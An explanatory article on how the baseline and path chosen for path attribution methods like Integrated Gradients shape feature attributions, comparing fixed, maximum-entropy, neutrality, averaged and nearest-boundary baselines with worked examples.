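# Learned, optimized and counterfactual baselines for path attribution

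## What is a path attribution, and why does its baseline matter?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among the features of the input. Each pixel of a photograph, word of a sentence or entry in a patient's record receives a number for its share of the output. A doctor who reads a model's grade for a retinal scan can use these numbers to find the part of the scan behind the grade, and a developer can use them to catch a model that relies on the wrong cue. Path attribution methods, one family of these techniques, compute the shares by adding up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the input being explained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the best known of these methods, Integrated Gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

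Users of IG have to supply the baseline. Different baselines generally produce different explanations of the same prediction, and *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) reports that there is no consensus on which baseline is best. Researchers have therefore tried to spare users this decision by letting an optimization, a search for altered inputs or the model itself determine the baseline, the path or both. We need a little mathematics to tell whether such a proposal removes an arbitrary choice or only moves it somewhere less visible.

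### From gradients to paths

The model f takes an input x, a list of n numeric features x₁ to xₙ, and returns one number f(x), such as the probability that an image classifier assigns to the label "goldfinch". The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes as xᵢ changes, with all other features held fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives.

The gradient at x can fail to show a feature's importance, as Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the model's only feature appears to have no importance. Researchers use the term saturation for a stretch where the output hardly changes. In a model with many features, individual partial derivatives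 can stay large on such a stretch because their effects cancel. Real networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded a photograph in from a baseline, and the network's output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

A path attribution gets around this by looking at the whole route from a baseline x′ to x. The baseline stands for the absence of whatever the features convey. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by analogy with blame: people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. The path is a curve γ(α), with α running from 0 to 1, that starts at γ(0) = x′ and ends at γ(1) = x. Feature i then receives

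Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γ′ᵢ(α) dα

The first factor is the partial derivative at the current point of the path. The second, γ′ᵢ(α), is how fast the path moves feature i. A feature's total therefore changes only while the path moves that feature and the output responds to it.

IG uses the straight line, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). On a straight line every feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out in front of the integral:

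IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

IG multiplies the change in a feature from baseline to input by the feature's average partial derivative along the path. In the one-feature model with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the change is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, which is the entire rise in the output.

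The match between that 1 and the rise in the output holds in general. By the chain rule, the sum over all features of ∂f/∂xᵢ · γ′ᵢ is the rate at which f changes along the path. Integrating that rate from start to finish gives the total change, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, holds for every baseline and every path if the model is reasonably smooth. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two endpoints fix the total, but the division among the features still depends on the path. Completeness cannot help anyone choose a baseline or a path, because all of them satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues single out the straight line for other reasons, chiefly a symmetry axiom.

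### Computing the integral

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum. It evaluates the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking completeness by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′), and raising m if the two differ. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, still describe a black baseline with 200 steps as standard practice.

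The check can pass even when the attributions are wrong. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap the check measures is exactly the numerical error in the total, so errors in single features can cancel. For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + (x₁² − x₂²)/2, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The true IG values are 1.5 and 0.5. A one-step sum that evaluates the gradient at the input returns 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to 2, so the one-step result passes even though each value is off by 0.5.

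Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured errors of this kind on real networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece of the line, and adding up the pieces gives IG exactly. On three networks for CIFAR10, a dataset of small images, they compared these exact values with the usual sum, using a black baseline and as many steps as the completeness check called for. The usual sum had a mean relative error of between 25% and 45%. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer points.

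More computation reduces those errors by bringing the estimate closer to the integral's one correct value, but it can't determine what the baseline should be.

### One prediction, five attributions

Suppose f(x) = x₁ · x₂ is a worker's pay, where x₁ is the hours worked and x₂ is the hourly rate. We want to explain the prediction for two hours at a rate of 1, so x = (2, 1) and f(x) = 2. The partial derivative with respect to hours is the rate, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂, and the partial derivative with respect to the rate is the hours, ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁.

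With the baseline (0,0), the straight line to (2,1) passes through the points (2α, α). Along this line, the rate averages ½ and the hours average 1, so hours receive 2 · ½ = 1 and the rate receives 1 · 1 = 1.

With the baseline (0,1), which is zero hours at the full rate, only the hours change. The rate stays at 1, so hours receive 2 · 1 = 2 and the rate receives nothing. With the baseline (2,0), which is two unpaid hours, only the rate changes. Hours stay at 2, so the rate receives 1 · 2 = 2 and hours receive nothing.

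With the baseline back at (0,0), changing only the path also changes the attribution. If the path first raises the hours from 0 to 2, pay stays at zero because the rate is still zero. Raising the rate from 0 to 1 then increases pay by 2. The whole increase occurs while the rate is changing, so the attribution is (0,2). If the path raises the rate first, the same reasoning gives (2,0).

| Baseline | Path | Hours (x₁) | Rate (x₂) |
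|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | straight line | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | straight line | 2 | 0 |
| (2,0) | straight line | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0) | hours first, then rate | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0) | rate first, then hours | 2 | 0 |

All five rows satisfy completeness and contain no mistakes, and all three baselines have output 0. The hours explain the pay when the baseline is not working at all, and the rate explains it when the baseline is working for free. Sarpong and Commey use nearly the same function to argue that each answer is valid relative to its baseline, because each baseline sets up a different comparison. This argument is weaker for the last two rows, which compare the same two situations and differ only in the order of the imagined changes.

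Any baseline of the form (a,0) also has output 0, and from it IG attributes 1 − a/2 to hours and 1 + a/2 to the rate. Since a can be any number, if we require only that the baseline's output be zero, IG can split the total of 2 in this example between the two features in any way, including splits where one share is negative.

### What the 2017 paper required of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless ask first for a baseline x′ with a near-zero output, because it makes the attributions easier to interpret. If f(x′) is close to 0, the attributions add up to roughly f(x), and a reader can treat them as shares of the prediction without keeping the baseline in mind.

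They add a second requirement because the first is too weak. To explain why a network labels a picture "elephant", someone could take a picture of a microscope and apply a tiny, carefully designed perturbation that makes the network's score for "elephant" zero. This adversarial example meets the first requirement, but the attribution may then mix artifacts of the baseline with properties of the elephant picture. The baseline should therefore also convey a complete absence of signal, so that the attribution reflects only the input.

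No formula defines an absence of signal, and the paper justifies its image and text baselines on different grounds. For images, it uses black, which people would intuitively regard as showing nothing. It concedes that an image of pure noise would also qualify, but prefers black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, it sets the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word, to all zeros. This doesn't correspond to any valid text, but the paper defends it on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero would represent a completely unimportant word. Neither example gives much guidance to a user with blood tests or sensor readings.

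### Why black pixels receive nothing

With a black image as the baseline, IG gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, however strongly the network depends on it. This well-known defect comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula, which is 0 for a black pixel because its value is 0 in both the input and the baseline. In Sturmfels and colleagues' photograph of a killer whale, IG with a black baseline leaves the black parts of the animal unmarked. A white baseline would leave the white parts unmarked.

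*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) observes that, on a straight path, a feature's attribution shrinks toward zero as its value approaches the baseline's, so a black baseline underweights very dark pixels as well as black ones. Conversely, *GANMEX* (2020) notes that fixed baselines often overemphasize the areas where the input happens to differ from them.

Sturmfels and colleagues give an example outside vision. A model trained on health records has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient arrives with a recorded level of 0, which would be fatal. With the common default baseline of all zeros, blood sugar receives an attribution of exactly 0. This would be right if zero meant "no information", since a missing feature should get no credit. But the formula treats a value the same way whether it means "missing" or is a measurement.

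### What the common alternatives do

Sturmfels and colleagues examined the obvious alternative baselines using Inception V4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each alternative fixed one problem but introduced another.

The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image that differs most from the input at each pixel. No pixel can match it, so no pixel gets zero attribution just for equaling the baseline. But this image contains a lot of information about the input, so it poorly represents missing information. A blurred copy of the input comes closer to what people mean by that. However, blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, so pixels that resemble their neighbors barely differ from the baseline and receive little attribution, while fine detail receives a lot.

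Random baselines avoid favoring one color or texture. The paper tests images of uniform noise and images made by adding Gaussian noise to the input. By chance, some random pixels will be close to the corresponding input pixels, and those again receive almost no attribution. The natural fix is to average the attributions over many baselines. These can also be drawn from the training data, a method called expected gradients. It needs more samples to converge than IG with one baseline. It also requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single one, and the paper raises the possibility that this only postpones the problem. Averaging is still a common remedy. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over baselines drawn from background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

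The comparison of candidate baselines used 1,000 correctly classified images. It removed the pixels that each attribution ranked highest, either replacing them with the mean value or blurring them, and measured how fast the output for the true class fell. This is a form of deletion test; an insertion test adds pixels back in the same order. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others, and the blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring. A further test removed a box around the attribution's center of mass. In that test all the baselines performed about the same, only slightly better than a random map, plausibly because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

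They did not pick a winner from these results, because the widths of the blur and of the Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary, every method got 500 samples although constant baselines need fewer, and an image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the network's training data. Judging the maps by eye is no more reliable. On a version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, a plain edge detector produced maps that looked more sensible than those of expected gradients, even though the network relied on the corner and only expected gradients showed this.

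The blurred baseline does well when the deletion test blurs pixels, which points to a deeper problem with the test. It needs a baseline too, since something has to replace the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, IG and three other methods achieve the best possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero. When the replacement is uniform noise, different methods are optimal.

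The choice of baseline still matters in newer measurements. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, scored attributions for 500 ImageNet images by the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. Plain IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean-color image and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score. The ranking differed for other paths. Guided IG, which uses gradients along the way to choose its path, did best with the mean-color image. Spectral IG, the paper's own method, adds coarse structure before fine detail and did best with zero, the worst of the three baselines for plain IG.

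The best baseline can also depend on the network. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines on two networks and measured how well the attributions overlapped with the outline of the object. Compared with a black baseline, uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% on one network, but it gave the best overlap of all twelve on the other. Their test used a variant of IG that weights the gradients differently, so the figures do not apply to plain IG, but they do not support the idea that one fixed baseline will suit every model.

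Many later proposals therefore drop the fixed baseline or the fixed path. Some use the model to choose the baseline, for example by taking a point on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, or the nearest input that the model classifies differently. The nearest-input criterion produces the kind of adversarial baseline that the 2017 paper warned against. Others choose the path, for example to avoid regions where the gradients are large and erratic. Still others train a baseline or a path to do well on a score. If that score is a deletion test, it already depends on a choice of what replaces a deleted pixel.

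## Can the model's own output pick the baseline?

Several researchers define the baseline by the model's output, because anyone can check that output, while people can disagree about whether a black image contains information. They look for an input for which the output favors no class, falls exactly on a decision threshold or equals the model's average prediction. This works for blood tests and sensor readings as well as for images.

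It also avoids a weakness of fixed values, which depend on how the data encode a feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert et al., 2022) describes a linear model with a feature for sex. With a baseline of zeros, a man's attribution for this feature is 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1. Recoding doesn't affect which inputs have a neutral output.

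However, researchers disagree about which output is neutral, and a huge number of inputs usually share any given output.

### Which output counts as neutral?

Suppose a classifier's last step is a softmax, which turns ten raw scores, called logits, into ten class probabilities that add up to 1. If the model gives an input's predicted class a probability of 0.9, then by completeness the attributions add up to 0.9 minus the baseline's probability for the same class. The amount to explain therefore depends on how we define a "neutral" baseline.

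| Requirement on the baseline | Probability of the explained class | Other nine classes | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero score | about 0 | any values that add up to 1 | 0.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 each | 0.8 |
| Average prediction, if 30% of the data belong to the class | about 0.3 | their own averages | 0.6 |
| Decision threshold of 0.5 | 0.5 | any values that add up to 0.5 | 0.4 |

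Sundararajan and colleagues first ask for a baseline with a near-zero score, which concerns only one class. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes. With ten classes, it is highest when each probability is 0.1. The average prediction depends on the data, and would also be about 0.1 for each class if the ten classes were equally common.

With two classes, an output at the 0.5 threshold has maximum entropy. With ten, an input can have a probability of 0.5 for one class and 0.056 for each of the others, which is a clear prediction. Such an input isn't on the decision boundary either, because no two classes tie for first place.

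What counts as a neutral output also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defends the all-zero baseline as roughly neutral to the output, though it calls the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". If a network has no bias terms and its activation functions pass through the origin, a zero input makes every logit exactly zero, and in other networks the logits are often near zero. But with ten classes, logits of zero become probabilities of 0.1 each, so an input that scores zero in logits gives the maximum-entropy output in probabilities.

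A regression model predicts a quantity, so it has no classes that could tie. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner et al., 2021) therefore treats the reference value as a setting that users should choose to fit their question. If a model estimates from a photograph that someone is 62, a comparison with age 0 mostly explains why the person looks like an adult, while a comparison with age 55 is more likely to show the features that separate 62 from 55.

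### The Maximum Entropy Baseline

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that most baselines are uninformative only to people. A black image tells us nothing, but it is highly informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan's baseline is instead the input that leaves the model most uncertain:

x′ = argmax over x of H(softmax(z(x)))

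Here z(x) is the list of logits and H is the entropy. Tan searches in two ways for the baseline that maximizes the entropy. The first adjusts each pixel separately by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the image in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. The second gives all pixels the same value and tries the values in the valid range. Neither search uses the input being explained, so the same baseline can be used for all of a model's predictions.

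Tan first tested the idea on toy tables of 10,000 rows in which some features jointly determine the label and the rest are irrelevant. A correct explanation should give all credit to the relevant features. Tan trained a small network to perfect accuracy on each table, ran 100-step IG from each single-value baseline and measured how far each result was from the correct explanation. The error was lowest near the value where the entropy peaked. The main plots are an unfair comparison with the zero baseline because they explain an input of all zeros, for which IG with that baseline must return zero for every feature. But plots for three other inputs show the same pattern.

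Real data don't come with correct explanations to compare against, so for MNIST, Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, including IG itself. On two networks, the single-value baselines that agreed best with the vote clustered near the entropy peak, which was also close to zero. On two others, the peak was far from zero, and the best baselines shifted part of the way toward it. This suggests that zero often works as a baseline because it is often close to the peak, and that it should fail when the peak is far from zero.

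Tan also changed the deletion test. The usual version assumes that a lower class score means less information. Tan used gradient descent to find valid inputs with much lower scores than the usual replacement images, so by this measure the replacement images still contain information. Tan's version replaces pixels with their values in the Maximum Entropy Baseline and records how much the entropy rises. No input has higher entropy than the baseline, so replacing every pixel always ends at the point of least information.

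The new test is consistent, but it favors the baseline it is meant to judge, because both rest on the same criterion and even use the same image. The Maximum Entropy Baseline still did not always win. These are the mean scores, where higher is better:

| Network and dataset | Random map | Zero baseline | Best baseline not based on entropy | Maximum entropy, single value | Maximum entropy, free pixels |
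|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.010 | 0.272 | 0.274 (three tied) | 0.277 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.160 | 0.531 | 0.531 (zero) | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.322 | 0.383 | 0.451 (Gaussian noise) | 0.390 | 0.445 |

The free-pixel version was clearly ahead on only one of the three networks. It scored below a zero baseline on the convolutional network and below a Gaussian noise baseline on ResNet18.

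### One output level, many baselines

A requirement on one output is a single equation, so the 784-pixel MNIST images that satisfy it typically form a surface with 783 dimensions. Maximum entropy requires ten equal probabilities, which gives nine independent equations and still leaves about 775 dimensions. In the example f(x) = x₁ · x₂, baselines with the same output could split the total in any way, and the same is true for a model with no interaction between its features.

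Suppose a lender scores applicants with f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 10, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, both in units of $10,000. The lender approves anyone with a score above 0. We want to explain the score of 4 for an applicant with an income of 8 and savings of 6. A score of 0 is the natural reference, but every pair of income and savings that adds up to 10 gives that score. The model is linear, so IG gives each feature its difference from the baseline.

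| How to pick a baseline with a score of 0 | Baseline | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the score from (0,0) | (5,5) | 3 | 1 |
| Nearest point to the applicant | (6,4) | 2 | 2 |
| Both features at the same percentile of the population | (7,3) | 1 | 3 |
| A typical borderline applicant with high income and low savings | (9,1) | −1 | 5 |

The third row assumes incomes are evenly spread between 4 and 12 and savings between 0 and 8. All four baselines have exactly the required output. Although only the rule for picking the baseline changed, income is the main reason for the score in the first row and counts against the applicant in the last.

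Some of these rules also make the attributions depend on the encoding again. If the lender recorded savings in units of $5,000, the set of borderline applicants would stay the same, but distances would change. Using the nearest point as the baseline would then attribute 3.2 to income and 0.8 to savings, instead of 2 to each.

Tan's free-pixel search resembles the first row, because gradient ascent ends at a peak that depends on the starting image. The single-value search usually has one answer, but only because it is limited to uniform gray images, a restriction that doesn't follow from maximizing entropy. One adjustable number generally can't satisfy nine equations, so the result is only the most uncertain gray image. Maximum entropy therefore doesn't determine the baseline in either search. Chen and colleagues add that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

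More elaborate searches have the same problem. *FRInGe* also aims for equal class probabilities, but it starts from the input being explained, and its step-size limits and smoothness penalties partly determine which baseline it reaches.

*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* reverses the requirement. The baseline should have nearly the same logits as the input, but every pixel should differ by at least a set amount δ. If the baseline and the input lie on the same linear piece of the network, the attributions reflect the weights the network uses for that input. Matching the logits encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. Plain IG from such a baseline would produce attributions that add up to about zero, because the two outputs are nearly equal. The method therefore also discards path gradients that fail a check on their sign and size.

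Its search starts from a blurred copy of the input and changes it step by step until the logits match, so the blur width, the step size and δ all affect which baseline it finds. On a ResNet-50 network, the method scored 0.531 on insertion minus deletion, against 0.371 for IG with a black baseline. With a black baseline, the method's own score fell to 0.381, so nearly all of the gain came from the baseline. The paper reports that the results are largely insensitive to the settings within a sensible range. That is useful in practice, but a search that started somewhere else entirely would satisfy the requirement on the logits equally well.

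### The neutrality baseline

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, directly address the problem of many solutions. Their method is for Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features. The baseline supplies the values of the missing features. They call an output α neutral if the model's user decides one way when the prediction is above α and the other way when it is below. For a lender who rejects applicants with a default risk above 50%, α is 0.5.

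They then add a second principle to pick one point. A "fair" baseline places every feature at a matching position in its own distribution. A feature that raises the output takes its p-th quantile, the value that a share p of the population falls below, and a feature that lowers the output takes its quantile for 1 − p. In a model of default risk with p = 0.3, debt would be at its 30th percentile and income at its 70th.

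For a single-layer network, which applies one increasing function to a weighted sum, this reduces the search to one number, p. At p = 0 every feature has the value that minimizes the output, and at p = 1 the value that maximizes it. The output changes continuously in between, so it must equal α for some p. The algorithm raises p from 0 in small steps until the output is within a tolerance of α. If the function is strictly increasing, the solution is unique.

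In a deeper network, a feature can raise the output in one place and lower it in another, so there is no simple order to follow. Izzo and colleagues copy the network's units until it becomes a tree of single-layer networks. They then work backward from the output to find the value each unit must return for the final result to be α. This gives a separate baseline for each copy of a unit in the first hidden layer. A network with three hidden layers of ten units and one output would need 1,000 baselines, and each further layer of ten would multiply that by ten. A person can't inspect these baselines as a single reference input, and ordinary IG can't use them as the start of a path.

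The experiments compared the neutrality baseline with zeros, averages, samples from the data and the most distant observation. They used 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each and a credit card client dataset with 23 features. As features were removed in order of importance, only the neutrality baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. However, confidence had to end at zero with this baseline because its output is 0.5 by design.

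A second test, called ROAR, is more informative because it replaces the top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much performance drops. Sampling from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, while the neutrality baseline did best on the credit data. The paper concludes that the two methods rank features about equally well.

The quantile rule has an advantage over picking the nearest point, because a change of units doesn't affect it. But it follows from fairness to features, not from neutrality. It also treats each feature separately, so it ignores correlations. If people with middling incomes nearly always have either large savings or none, the rule can still produce a person with middling income and middling savings. The existence proof requires continuous distributions, which rules out yes-or-no features.

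### Averaging over neutral observations

In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) criticizes Izzo and colleagues for reducing a set of neutral inputs to one synthetic point that may be unlike anything in the data. Hentschel proposes keeping the whole set and using the data to determine how much each part counts. Hentschel does this for Shapley values in this paper and applies the same principle to IG in a companion paper.

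Hentschel also uses a different neutral level, the model's average prediction f₀ = E[f(X)], to explain why the model's prediction differs from it. The average input doesn't generally produce f₀, because the model is nonlinear. Predictions for samples from the full dataset do average to f₀, but individual ones can be far above or below it. Hentschel wants each reference to be neutral on its own, so the reference distribution is the data restricted to inputs with f(X) = f₀.

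Few observations match f₀ exactly, so in practice the method uses those that come close:

1. Compute the prediction for every observation in the sample, and subtract f₀.
2. Take the m observations whose predictions are nearest to f₀.
3. Slide this window up or down the list of predictions until the average prediction inside it is as close to f₀ as possible.
4. Compute the attribution with each selected observation as the reference, and average the results.

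With several classes, the same steps apply to logit vectors after rescaling. No step uses random sampling, so repeated runs give the same result. The averaging also works with IG. Each run satisfies completeness, so the averaged attributions sum to f(x) minus the selected observations' average prediction, which is close to f₀.

This is the most convincing answer to the problem of many solutions, because every reference is a real observation and the weights have a clear meaning. It still needs a principle beyond neutrality, which is that references should be as common in the comparison as they are in the data. In the lending example, if most of the lender's borderline applicants have an income of 9 and savings of 1, savings get nearly all the credit. At a lender whose borderline applicants are mostly retirees with an income of 4 and savings of 6, income would get nearly all the credit, although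 the model and the applicant are the same. That is reasonable if we want to compare the applicant with the lender's own customers, but then the choice of dataset is part of the explanation.

Hentschel calls the question about the average prediction canonical, but also allows a decision threshold in place of f₀. The average depends on whether it is taken over probabilities or logits. For classifiers, Hentschel averages logits after subtracting each input's mean logit. Suppose one of ten classes makes up 30% of the data, the other nine split the remainder equally, and the model always gives the correct class a logit 10 higher than the others. The average probability of the common class is then 0.30, but averaging the logits and converting the result into a probability gives 0.51.

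An accurate classifier also leaves hardly any observations near the neutral level. A good digit classifier, for example, is confident about nearly every digit. Hentschel proposes widening the window and reporting how far its average prediction is from f₀. However, a window with equal numbers of all ten digits could have the right average without containing any neutral images. The references would then be neutral only on average, which is Hentschel's objection to using the full dataset.

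### No signal or conflicting signals?

A neutral output can mean that an input contains no evidence, or that it contains strong evidence on both sides. An applicant with an income of 10 and no savings has a score of 0, as does one with 5 of each. If the first applicant is the baseline, our applicant's income receives −2 and savings receive 6, because the attribution also reflects the drop from the baseline's very high income. Likewise, a classifier may be equally unsure about a gray square and a photograph of a cat and a dog.

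Entropy does not distinguish these cases, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 20 both give ten probabilities of 0.1. Checking the logits too would catch some conflicting baselines, but not all, because positive and negative evidence can cancel before reaching the logits.

How much this matters depends on what the baseline is for. It is a serious problem for Tan, who argues that maximum entropy means minimum information. Tan blames the poor scores of the maximum-distance baseline on the information it contains, but an equally detailed image would satisfy the entropy objective if its evidence for the different classes balanced. It matters less for Izzo and colleagues, who only need a case that leaves the user undecided. A borderline applicant with a high income and no savings is a good point of comparison for a lender, as long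 as nobody describes the result as a comparison with no information. The same is true of Hentschel's references, which are real cases with features of their own.

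## What changes when the baseline is the nearest input with a different prediction?

One of the four rules that gave the lender's applicant four different explanations was to use the nearest borderline case as the baseline. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that an explanation of a classification should show which features put the input on its side of the decision boundary, so the most relevant comparison is with the closest input that the model classifies differently. A black image may be far from that part of the boundary, and the gradients along the path from it to the input may reflect parts of the model that have little to do with the case.

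### Explaining a decision by its boundary

The argument starts with a linear classifier, which predicts one class where f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where f is 0, and the weight vector w is normal (perpendicular) to it. Wang and colleagues consider w the only faithful explanation of the classifier. The gradient of f equals w everywhere, so a saliency map, which is the gradient at the input, already provides this explanation.

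A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Inputs that activate the same units form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Within a polytope P, the network is a linear function with fixed weights w_P, so the decision boundary consists of flat segments. The gradient at x is perpendicular to the plane where the linear function for x's polytope would reach zero. That plane may lie outside the polytope, where a different function applies, so it may not be part of the real boundary. Even if it is part of the boundary, another segment may be closer to x.

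Suppose a lender's score is f(x) = min(x₁, 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts by which an applicant's income and savings exceed the required minimum. The lender approves anyone with a positive score. A small ReLU network can compute this score, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). An applicant at (3,2) has a score of 3. The gradient there is (1,0), which has only an income component and is perpendicular to the boundary segment x₁ = 0, at a distance of 3. The segment x₂ = 0 is closer, at a distance of 2. At its closest point, (3,0), the gradient on the approved side is (0,4), which has only a savings component.

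Wang and colleagues define two attributions from this closest point. Let c be the class that the model predicts for x, and let x′ be the closest input with a different prediction. The boundary saliency map is the gradient at x′:

B(x) = ∂f_c/∂x (x′)

In the example, it is (0,4). It describes only one segment, and even a small network has many segments near any input. Boundary IG therefore runs ordinary IG with x′ as the baseline. This adds up the gradients of all the polytopes on the line from x′ to x, each weighted by the length of the line inside it. Every other point on this line is closer to x than x′ is, so it has the original prediction.

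On the line from (3,0) to (3,2), the gradient is (0,4) for the first 37.5% of the way and (1,0) for the rest, which averages to (0.625, 1.5). Multiplying by the change from baseline to input, (0,2), gives an attribution of (0,3). IG with a zero baseline gives (3,0), which assigns all the attribution to income instead of savings. Both results make sense, because a higher income would raise this applicant's score and more savings would not, but a drop in savings is the smallest change that would lead to a rejection.

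### Searching for the nearest boundary point

Finding the exact closest point is as hard as proving that no input within a given distance of x has a different prediction. This problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear models, so an exact search can take impractically long on a large network. Wang and colleagues instead run three established attacks, which are algorithms for finding adversarial examples, and keep the closest result found within a time budget:

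- PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most weakens the current prediction, and pulls it back whenever it leaves a set radius around the input. The search tries a series of increasing radii.
- AutoPGD does the same but adjusts its own step size.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimizes the size of the perturbation together with a penalty for leaving the prediction unchanged.

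The distance the attacks find is only an upper bound on the true distance, and how tight it is depends on the attacks. In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022) report that adding CW to PGD cut the average distance on a standard CIFAR10 network from 0.412 to 0.120, so baselines found with PGD alone were more than three times as far away on average. On a standard ImageNet network, CW made almost no difference, and AutoPGD brought no visible improvement on any network.

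The angle between a perturbation and the decision boundary offers a partial check on whether the perturbation reaches the nearest input with a different prediction. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains that a minimal perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary, and shows that the perturbations found by DeepFool, another popular attack, often are not.

A more serious problem is that the search can fail. On the standard ImageNet network, it found an input with a different prediction for only 72.1% of images. For the rest, the method uses the last point that PGD reached, which still has the original prediction. More than a quarter of the baselines therefore did not meet the method's definition of a baseline.

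### One input, three nearest points

Even with a perfect search, the nearest input with a different prediction depends on how distance is defined. For example, a model with the linear margin f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ predicts one class where the margin is positive and the other where it is negative. At the input (1,2), the margin is 5, and IG with a zero baseline gives each feature its weight times its value, which is (3,2).

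Under the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest way to the boundary runs along the normal vector w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for the closest point. We can derive it by moving from x to x − t·w and asking when the margin reaches zero. Each unit of t lowers the margin by w·w = ‖w‖², so t must be f(x)/‖w‖². Feature i then changes by f(x)·wᵢ/‖w‖² between baseline and input. IG multiplies this change by the weight:

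IGᵢ = f(x) · wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² = 9 + 1 = 10, so the attributions are 5 · 9/10 = 4.5 and 5 · 1/10 = 0.5.

The L∞ norm measures distance by the largest change in any one feature, so the nearest point on the boundary is reached by changing all features by the same amount. Each feature's share of the attribution is then proportional to |wᵢ| instead of wᵢ². The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the nearest point is reached by changing only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|, and that feature receives all the attribution.

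| Baseline | Position | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Nearest under L2 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearest under L∞ | (−0.25, 0.75) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Nearest under L1 | (−0.67, 2) | 5 | 0 |

All four baselines, including zero, lie on the boundary, so the boundary principle permits all four attributions, and only the norm separates the last three. Wang and colleagues use the L2 norm. One could defend this choice because the path then follows the boundary's normal vector, but whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the units. That is why recording savings in smaller units changed the lender's nearest-point attributions. Units matter less for images, where all pixels share a scale, than for a table of blood tests measured in different units.

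The range of valid inputs also affects the result. If neither feature can be negative, the only boundary point left is (0,0), and every norm gives (3,2).

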